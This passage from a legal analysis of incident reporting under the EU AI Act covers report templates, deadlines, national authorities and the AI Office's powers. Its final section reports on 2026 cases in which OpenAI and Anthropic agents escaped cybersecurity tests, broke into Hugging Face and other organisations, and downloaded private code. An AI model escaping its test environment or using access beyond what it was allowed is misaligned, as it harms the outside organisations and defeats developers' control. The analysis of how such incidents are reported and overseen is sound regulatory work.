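3. **Chain of events.** What led to the incident, directly or indirectly. If another company's system was involved, this is probably where the provider would mention it.
4. **Model.** Which model was involved.
5. **Evidence.** A description of the available material on the model's involvement, which could include conversation logs.
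6. **Response.** What the provider has done or intends to do.
7. **Recommendations.** What, if anything, the AI Office or national authorities should do. A provider might suggest warning other companies about a method that hackers used.
8. **Root cause.** Which outputs of the model led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented.
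9. **Patterns.** Anything from monitoring after release that the provider can reasonably connect with the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report must cover points 1 to 7, while the root cause and the patterns can be reported later. If the provider does not yet know something, it says so in the report. It may redact information where other EU law requires this, for instance to protect personal data.

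Point 9 gives the AI Office some information on near misses, which are not reportable on their own. If a model nearly helps someone sabotage a power station, the AI Office will see this in an incident report only if a related serious incident also happens. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of "incident" that includes near misses.

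The law firm act legal notes that one would expect the template to have a field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests that it has none. With new reports every four weeks, AI Office staff could easily lose track of which version is current.

The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this to data-breach notifications under the General Data Protection Regulation, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement covers the act of reporting but does not give providers immunity for what the report reveals. A provider that is honest about the root cause may have to describe how its safeguards failed, and the AI Office could then ask whether it had done enough to mitigate systemic risks.

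Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They concluded that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. In their example, the prospect of fines deters companies from voluntarily reporting to a regulator. Reporting to the AI Office is compulsory, so a provider also takes a risk by not reporting, and its decision may depend on how likely it thinks the Office is to find out anyway.

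MLex lists the template as a PDF and a Word file. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, providers must send their reports through EU SEND, a platform for submitting documents confidentially. The AI Office therefore seems to receive separate documents, which its staff would have to process before searching or comparing them systematically.

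Much of the template for the most capable models overlaps with the draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems. Both cover the dates, harm, corrective action and root cause, so an authority could match these fields fairly easily. Only the template for the most capable models covers recommendations to the authorities and near misses.

It would be harder to recognise that two reports concern the same event, because the high-risk form has no field for the model and none of the nine points is specifically about the system in which the model ran. Someone would have to connect the reports from their descriptions. Adding one field to each form would largely solve this.

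### Signatories and other providers

Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. A company that modifies someone else's model usually does not become a provider. According to the European Commission, it becomes one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Signing changes how a provider shows that it complies, and the European Commission describes the consequences in its guidelines:

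- **Providers that signed the whole Code** can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard, is available. The Commission will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account to reduce a fine.
- **Providers that signed only some chapters** lose these advantages for the others. A company that signed the copyright chapter but not the one on safety and security gains nothing for its incident reports.
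- **Providers that did not sign** have to show that they comply by other adequate means and tell the AI Office what measures they have taken. The Commission suggests a comparison with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* covers the best-known refusal, by the technology company Meta in July 2025.

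The deadlines in the Code are not legally binding, even on signatories. If a signatory reports a theft of model weights after nine days instead of five, it breaks a commitment, but the Commission would still have to establish an undue delay under Article 55 before it could fine the company. This should be fairly easy to establish against a company that agreed to the five-day deadline and harder against one that never signed, although the Commission could cite the Code as evidence of what other developers consider feasible.

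A signatory might also argue that the theft was not a serious incident, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the definition in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. But the five-day deadline would then apply only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. The signatories agreed to a separate deadline for stolen weights, so they are unlikely to have understood it that way.

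The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by approving the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity in the EU. Companies that refused to sign would presumably then have to follow the same deadlines.

### When a report is missing or thin

The AI Office first has to notice that a report is missing. It can learn of an incident from the press or from a company that builds on the model, which can lodge a complaint under Article 89(2). Employees may also inform it, and the Code's examples of good practice include not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

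Once it suspects a problem, the AI Office has four main powers:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** It can demand documents and answers. For a thin report, this is the obvious first step, because the Office could simply ask for the missing root cause analysis.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** It can evaluate the model itself, which would be useful if it doubted the provider's explanation of what went wrong.
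- **Measures (Article 93).** It can request that the provider reduce the risk or, in a grave case, recall the model from the market.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

The Commission can impose these fines on providers that breach Article 55 or give incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Model providers are therefore more exposed to fines than most providers of high-risk systems, whose penalty for failing to report depends on national law.

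None of the four powers applied before 2 August 2026, a year after the duty to report took effect. During that year, the Commission could decide which models counted as posing systemic risk but otherwise had to rely on cooperation. It also promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith.

Failures from that first year may still have consequences. The Commission has announced fines for providers that are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. If a company should have reported an incident in June 2026 and still had not done so in August, the Commission could probably act, because the failure continued into the period in which it can impose fines. It is much more doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company that reported in July, several weeks late.

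Models that were on the market before August 2025 have an extension until 2 August 2027. The extension can also cover newer versions of these models, because the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A version released in 2026 can therefore count as an old model if an earlier version from the same run was on the market before August 2025, and its provider could put off incident reports for another year. A model from a new pre-training run gets no extension.

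## Which authority receives a report

A company reports a serious incident to the authority that supervises the product. For most high-risk systems, this is a market surveillance authority in the member state where the incident occurred. The AI Office now usually supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms.

### National authorities and single points of contact

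Each member state had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. It also had to appoint a notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems and plays no part in incident reporting. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.

Governments have used this freedom in very different ways, as the Future of Life Institute shows in its overview of national plans:

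- **Cyprus** gave every role to one body, the Commissioner of Communications.
- **Ireland** divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. A government minister became the single point of contact, and a new National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2026.
- **The Netherlands** published a draft law in April 2026 under which ten regulators, including the central bank, would supervise AI in their own sectors. The data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would coordinate them.

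When Ireland announced its choice in September 2025, its government said it was one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Cypriot arrangement is easier for providers, though, because they have only one authority to report to. Sector regulators know the business they supervise. A financial supervisor that receives a report about a credit-scoring tool, for example, already understands how banks decide on loans. But each regulator then needs its own AI expertise, and some may receive a report only once every few years.

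The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. Hungary nevertheless appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development, whose job presumably also includes promoting business.

Article 73 reports go to the market surveillance authority, which is not necessarily the country's single point of contact. In Ireland, it could be any of 15 bodies. Germany's single point of contact is the sole contact for the Commission and for counterpart authorities in other member states, according to the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator that the German government has chosen as its main AI authority. The contact point also serves the public, so a provider can presumably ask it for the right address. But lawmakers did not say whether a report sent to the wrong authority still meets the deadline. Since a provider may have only two days to report,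 it would be safer finding the address before it starts selling.

### How many states have designated authorities

By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest count. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated no authority. Germany, France and Poland were still working on their laws.

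This count slightly understates how prepared countries are to receive incident reports. Spain is among the 12 because it still lacks a notifying authority, but its AI supervisory agency has existed since 2023 and is already a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact.

The institute's account of Denmark may be too optimistic. It cites a Danish law that has named three market surveillance authorities since August 2025. But according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), from the Danish newspaper B.T., the country had still not designated national supervision on 6 August 2026. Both could be right if the law covers only part of the AI Act.

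Official records lag behind national laws and appointments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marks three of these, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. The same list has no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, all of which had passed laws or made appointments by June.

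*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 1 September 2026) is a more recent mapping but less useful for judging readiness. It lists 72 bodies in 30 countries, including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and finds that two thirds of the countries spread supervision across several regulators. But it identifies only 41 market surveillance authorities in total, which is hard to believe when Ireland alone has 15. It also classes the Netherlands as centralised despite the country's plan for ten regulators.

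The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that are late in designating an authority. The delay has done little harm to incident reporting so far, because hardly any Article 73 reports can fall due before December 2027. After that, a provider whose system causes an incident in a state without an authority may have nobody to report to, since Article 73 provides no substitute.

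### What the AI Office now supervises

The 2024 Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union rewrote Article 75(1) to make the Office "exclusively competent" for a larger set of systems:

- **Systems based on the provider's own general-purpose model.** This now includes cases where another company in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group, developed the model.
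- **AI in very large online platforms and search engines.** These are services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI system can be the platform or search engine itself, or a part of it.

The AI Office can supervise an AI system even if the underlying model does not pose systemic risk. For example, if a start-up trains a general-purpose model and builds a hiring tool on it, the AI Office supervises the tool, even though the model is far too small for the reporting duty in Article 55 to apply.

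The Office has authority over the providers of these systems. It has authority over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking, so an employer that buys the start-up's hiring tool stays under national supervision.

Lawmakers left four kinds of system with other authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

1. AI systems related to products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys.
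2. AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply.
3. AI systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)".
4. AI systems for the administration of justice.

Whether the third exception applies depends on who provides the system. If a bank trains its own general-purpose model and builds a credit-scoring tool on it, the financial supervisor remains responsible. If a technology company builds the same tool on its own model and sells it to the bank, the AI Office supervises the technology company, while the financial supervisor still supervises the bank. The cross-reference to Article 74(6) is also odd, because that provision concerns only financial institutions. A literal reading would leave police and border authorities with no exception, which lawmakers cannot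 have intended.

None of the four exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms and search engines. The exceptions apply only to systems based on the provider's own model.

The boundary will probably cause disputes, because many companies adapt models that others have trained. A hiring-software firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's model remains under the national authorities, but it comes under the AI Office if it retrains the model heavily enough to count as the model's provider. Article 75 also has no rule for a tool that sends some tasks to the provider's own model and others to a competitor's, so the provider could argue for either authority.

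Lawmakers gave Article 75 no starting date of its own, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it.

### The AI Office as a market surveillance authority

Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems. Several of these powers would be useful after an incident. The Office can order a company to keep its data and documents, give access to the system and explain how it works. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question employees. The Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, which could help when the Office lacks staff in the country concerned.

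People who believe a company has broken the rules can complain directly to the Office. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened an online tool for complaints about matters within the Office's exclusive competence. A separate tool lets people who work with AI providers report suspected breaches confidentially.

Operators of platforms and search engines already have to assess risks and undergo audits under the Digital Services Act. According to Recital 32 of the amending law, the Office should start with these risk assessments and audits when it assesses the operators' AI systems, though it can still investigate afterwards.

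### Where an Article 73 report goes

Article 75(1a), which applies "by way of derogation from Article 73", requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's competence to report any serious incident to the Office instead of the national authority. The time limits of Article 73 still apply, and the Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home state.

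Lawmakers needed this separate rule because Article 73 sends reports to market surveillance authorities, which the Act defines as national authorities. The Office has the powers of such an authority but does not meet that definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows that the definition stayed the same.

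The rule simplifies reporting for a provider that sells in many countries. The German company with the biased hiring tool would send one report instead of three if it had built the tool on its own model.

Where *deployers* should report is less clear. An employer that identifies a serious incident must also inform "the relevant market surveillance authorities" under Article 26(5), which the Digital Omnibus did not change. The national authority is the better answer, because the employer itself remains under national supervision and Article 75(1a) mentions only providers. One could still argue that the relevant authority is the one that supervises the system, which would be the AI Office.

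The two reports on one incident would then first go to different authorities. If a French employer found that such a tool rejects older applicants, the employer would report it to the French authority, while the provider would report it to the AI Office.

### Five cases

The table assumes that the high-risk rules already apply and that the system is not exempt.

| Case | Who receives the provider's report | Legal basis |
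|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool built on another company's model | The market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred | Article 73(1) |
| The same tool, built by the model's own maker or a company in its group | The AI Office | Article 75(1a) |
| An assistant inside a very large platform | The AI Office, but only if the assistant is high-risk | Article 75(1)(b) and (1a) |
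| A system used by an EU institution | The European Data Protection Supervisor, with some doubt if the provider also made the model | Articles 3(48) and 74(9) |
| A systemic-risk model | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Article 55(1)(c) |

If the maker of a hiring tool switches from another company's model to its own, its future reports go to a different authority, even though the tool does the same job and may harm the same applicants. A single incident can also require reports from two companies. If the tool discriminates because of a flaw in another company's systemic-risk model, the toolmaker reports to the national authority and the model's developer reports to the AI Office.

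When one company makes both an AI system and its underlying model, it may have to send the AI Office two reports on the same incident, one for each, possibly with different deadlines. Lawmakers did not say whether one document can satisfy both duties, but it would be strange for the Office to insist on two.

An ordinary chatbot on a social network is not high-risk, so its provider does not have to report under Article 73, even if the chatbot seriously harms someone. An assistant that ranks job applicants on a very large professional network would be high-risk, because recruitment is one of the sensitive areas in Annex III.

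In that case it does not matter who made the model. If an outside supplier provides the assistant, the supplier still reports to the AI Office, because the assistant is part of the platform. If the supplier also sells the same software to small recruitment sites, it is unclear whether incidents there should be reported to the AI Office or to national authorities. The more natural reading is that the AI Office covers only the version on the platform, because the rule exists due to the platform's size.

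If the European Parliament buys a hiring tool built on another company's model, the European Data Protection Supervisor receives the incident report, because Article 3(48) puts the Supervisor in the place of the national authorities for EU institutions.

If the supplier of a system used by an EU institution also made the model, it is unclear which authority should receive the report. Under recital 31, the AI Office's exclusive competence does not include systems used by EU institutions. But Article 75(1) contains no such exception, and Article 75(1a) names the AI Office directly, so the substitution in Article 3(48) does not clearly affect it. The Supervisor is probably the right recipient, because the recital shows what lawmakers wanted and Article 74(9) makes the Supervisor the authority for EU institutions, but a cautious supplier would also send the AI Office a copy.

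The last row applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models do not have to report incidents involving those models, but they may have to report incidents involving high-risk systems they build on them.

### When a national authority wants the AI Office to act

A national authority can learn of a problem with a system it does not supervise, for instance from an employer's report. Article 75(2a) allows the authority to ask the AI Office to assess the matter if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement. The request has to name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it allegedly broke. It must go through the state's single point of contact.

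The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must tell the contact point whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If the French authority sent a request on 15 March 2028, the Office would have until 15 July to reply. Article 75(2a) sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. If the Office uses its powers, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

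The tool may keep rejecting applicants during those four months. The French authority could not order the provider to fix it, because the Office has exclusive competence over the provider. It could act against French employers that use the tool, since they remain under its supervision. This might protect applicants in France, but it would not protect those in Italy. Article 75 also does not let a national authority overrule the Office if the Office declines to act.

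The procedure depends on every state having a contact point, but in March 2026 the Commission's list still lacked contact points for 19 states. An authority in one of those states might instead use Article 75a(2), which also lets a national authority ask the Office to assess a case. It requires only a "reason to suspect" non-compliance and does not require a contact point. But it sets no deadline for a reply, so an authority that wants an answer within four months has to use the more formal procedure.

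### The case for centralisation and the Office's staff

The European Union justifies the transfer mainly on grounds of coherence. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models and very large platforms, and lawmakers did not want it to investigate a model while a national authority separately investigated the chatbot built on it. They also pointed to the reach of the largest platforms and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The coherence argument is especially good for incident reports, because the cause of a failure may lie in the model, and only the AI Office has special powers to examine models.

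National governments seem to have accepted centralized supervision in principle and negotiated its limits. MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* reports that they consolidated the Office's powers in a redraft and added due process guarantees for companies. The final law requires the Office to present preliminary findings before it decides against a company and to give the company access to the file. The exceptions for infrastructure, justice and finance suggest that governments were unwilling to give up supervision in fields where national regulators already had experience.

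Critics have since focused on whether the AI Office has enough staff. Its evaluation unit, which is only part of the Office, had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers over models took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the unit's staff to 160 by 2030, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reported. The Czech site expects that with so few officials, the Commission will mostly respond to complaints rather than check companies systematically. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continued criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

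Recital 29 calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, to do its work within reasonable timeframes. The new Article 64(3) makes part of this a binding duty. But it sets no figure and doesn't change the EU's budget procedure, so the Office could still fail to get the money.

Fines go into the general EU budget, so the Office cannot use them to fund itself. It can charge non-compliant companies for the full cost of supervision, which may help a little, but this charge does not clearly cover reading reports from companies that have followed the rules. The Office needs enough staff to read those reports before it can tell which incidents deserve an investigation.

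## The first reports to the AI Office in 2026

OpenAI filed the first publicly known incident report under Article 55 after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It filed no formal report on at least one other incident that year, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it to report the break-in.

### What happened and what the AI Office received

| Incident | How it became public | What reached the AI Office |
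|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Informal notice before OpenAI's announcement, and a report under the Act |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Informal notice before the announcement. It is unclear whether a formal report followed |
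| OpenAI's agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May 2026 | Independent researchers published an account on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board | Public by early September | Probably no formal report |

Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI explained the breach five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, and escaped from an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, and apparently nobody told them to attack a real company. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against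 OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. According to Faisal, it examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models with internet access. It stopped all such tests on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

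OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report by Foo from 31 July, quotes a Commission official who said that the two companies had informed it "bilaterally" and would send more information. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

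An informal briefing is much less useful to the AI Office than a report. A provider that only briefs officials does not have to fill in the Commission's template or send the regular updates that the Code of Practice requires of signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI reported in time, because the date of its report does not seem to be public. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this only from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. If OpenAI had already detected the escape through its own monitoring, the deadline was earlier.

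### RubyGems and the German-language website

Independent security researchers wrote on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

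The spokesperson's remarks, as Euractiv gives them, establish only that no report arrived. Euractiv's headline and opening present this as a failure to follow EU rules, though the article later says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German-language website. On 7 September, the Brussels Times and the news agency Belga quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI in connection with the website. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report the incident.

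Euractiv is probably right. The AI Office did have OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, and a spokesperson answering questions about the website could easily have mentioned it. Euractiv's article is also the later of the two and distinguishes the three OpenAI incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), published the day after the Brussels Times story, supports the claim that a report existed but does not resolve the conflict.

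Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may have mentioned the website in its report on Hugging Face, since the Code allows joint reports on similar incidents. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the report, so outsiders cannot check this.

### The AI Office's questions

When the two companies first contacted the Commission, the AI Office could not yet compel them to answer. It gained that power on 2 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent such providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. The Office also opened a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build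 on other companies' models. The channel could help with incident reporting, because these companies may see harm that the model's developer cannot.

In early September, the Commission publicly urged AI developers to take incident reporting seriously, according to Euractiv. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two October speeches in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave more detail. On 9 October, she told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests partly concerned whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 14 October, she said in Dublin that the requests also covered external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

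She did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did so the same day. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

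Faisal dates those requests to 14 October, but Virkkunen had already described the first requests on 9 October, so he may have mistaken the date of her Dublin speech for the date they were sent. The requests he describes could be the August ones or a later set.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Office found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. Their claim goes further than the Euronews account, which concerns voluntary documents from both companies. The Office may have been satisfied with the formal report but not with the other material, or the reverse.

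According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office probably would not have needed to ask companies how many incidents there were if it had received a report on each one. It may have been checking the companies' figures against its own, but the Scientific Panel had warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents might go unreported. Faisal writes that Virkkunen counted more than 20 documented cases in 2026 in which developers lost control of a model, and that OpenAI said on 1 October that it had notified more than 100 organisations of possible access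 by its agents. Some of those cases surely fell outside the duty to report, but only one report to the AI Office is publicly confirmed.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would concern the companies' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it could end without a decision on whether they should have reported more.

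### Was the Hugging Face break-in a serious incident?

The Hugging Face incident probably does not count as a serious incident under Article 3(49) alone. Nobody died or fell ill. A platform for AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and even if it did, the disruption would have to be irreversible as well as serious. Hugging Face lost control of some machines and private code for a time, and presumably spent money on the clean-up. But Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, so it would be hard to call it "serious harm to property".

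Of the four harms in the definition, the break-in most plausibly fits the infringement of fundamental rights obligations. Data protection is a right under the EU's Charter, and private repositories can contain personal data. If the agents had obtained such data about users in the EU, the incident might qualify. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, but they do not say this specifically of the Hugging Face break-in.

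The case for reporting is much stronger under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, which also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents. A cyberattack that a model carries out is related to the model in any ordinary sense, although the Commission seems to have been thinking mainly of attacks *on* models, such as the theft of weights. Agents that escape from a test have also breached their own developer's security. OpenAI was therefore right to report if the guidelines, which are not binding, are a correct reading of the Act.

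Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but say the definition arguably does not cover the attack. These positions are compatible if the reporting duty depends on more than the four harms, as it does under the guidelines.

The RubyGems incident may not be reportable. Even on the researchers' account, OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw, and a failed attempt causes none of the four harms and may not be a breach either. The website incident is harder to judge. If the site let anyone post messages, the agents did only what any visitor could do, but if they had to take it over first, this would look like a cybersecurity breach.

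US state laws are even less likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth requires that, outside a test designed to provoke deception, a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in meets all these conditions. The Commission's guidelines require neither deception nor a risk of catastrophe, so the EU duty covers more incidents than the state laws, provided courts uphold the guidelines.

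### Does the exemption for research and testing apply?

Both companies' models were being tested when they got out. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before the provider places them on the market or puts them into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

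He is right about the escape. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the definition of putting into service as supplying a system for first use by a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU, "for its intended purpose". The escape does not meet that definition because nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face.

But Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose *models*, whether or not a company has put a *system* into service. Under Article 2(1)(a), the relevant act for a model is placing it on the market, so Scannell's argument succeeds only if the models in the tests were not yet on the market.

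A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different answer. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the incident affected some of them. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

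This is sensible policy, but the wording of the Act gives it little support. Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit an accidental escape, because the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when their systems' output is used in the EU, and Pistillo discusses it as a possible basis for applying the Act to systems that companies use internally. But it refers only to systems, and it would be odd to say that Hugging Face "used" the output of agents that were attacking it.

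The Commission could still argue that the exemption was not meant to cover this case. Lawmakers presumably exempted laboratory tests because such tests do not endanger anyone outside the laboratory, which no longer holds once the agents reach other people's computers. The Court of Justice often interprets laws by their purpose and reads exceptions narrowly, so it might accept this argument.

A simpler argument applies to models that were already on the market. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it does not cover tests of a model that customers can already use. Euronews presents the dispute as one about models that were not yet on the EU market, but Arnold and Llerena call only one of OpenAI's two models unreleased, and Faisal says the same of only one of Anthropic's three. The date of each test therefore matters. For example, the exemption may cover a test of Claude Opus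 4.7 a month before its release, but not one a month afterwards.

The agents presumably ran on the same model as OpenAI's public products. OpenAI could object that they were not running on the product it sells because it had switched off the safety filters it uses in public, but this objection is weak, since such filters usually belong to the system around the model.

### Does an unreleased model count?

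Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover AI that a company uses only internally, unless the company developed it solely for scientific research. The Act would not cover testing before any internal use. On this view, it matters whether OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model for their ordinary work. Pistillo calls the question open. His argument is easier to make for systems than for models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a research exclusion.

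The Commission's guidelines offer another way to include an unreleased model. Since they count everything from one large pre-training run as the same model, a version that no customer has seen can belong to a model already on the market. The result depends on where the unreleased version came from:

- **A run whose first model came out in or after August 2025.** The model is already on the market, so the exemption for earlier testing does not apply and the provider has to report.
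- **A run whose first model came out before August 2025.** The exemption does not apply here either, but the provider can put off incident reports until August 2027.
- **A new run with no released model.** The exemption probably applies. The Commission would have to rely on its argument about effects outside the laboratory or show that the company's internal use amounts to placing the model on the market.

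A company's most capable new model will often come from a new run, so the exemption is most likely to cover the models that authorities know least about. If a model broke out of a test and its developer decided it was too dangerous to release, the model might never reach the market, and the developer might never owe a report. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

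Article 55 itself offers a good counterargument. Pistillo points out that for models the Act covers, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies throughout the lifecycle, including development before release. Tests of dangerous capabilities are an important part of such assessments. It would be strange if the Act required a provider to test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks but did not cover a cyberattack that happened during the test. This supports reporting for models that a company goes on to release, though not for those it abandons.

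Whether OpenAI and Anthropic had to report may not depend on the unreleased models, because both sets of incidents also involved named commercial models. If a serious incident involves even one model on the market, that model's provider must report it.

### When the provider judges first

Before the AI Office receives a report, a provider has to recognise an incident, decide that it is serious and conclude that no exemption applies. In 2026, OpenAI reported the incident that Euractiv describes as apparently the gravest of the company's known incidents, but did not formally report at least one of the others. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. That seems likely, although a narrow interpretation is defensible for an attempted attack that OpenAI says it cannot confirm.

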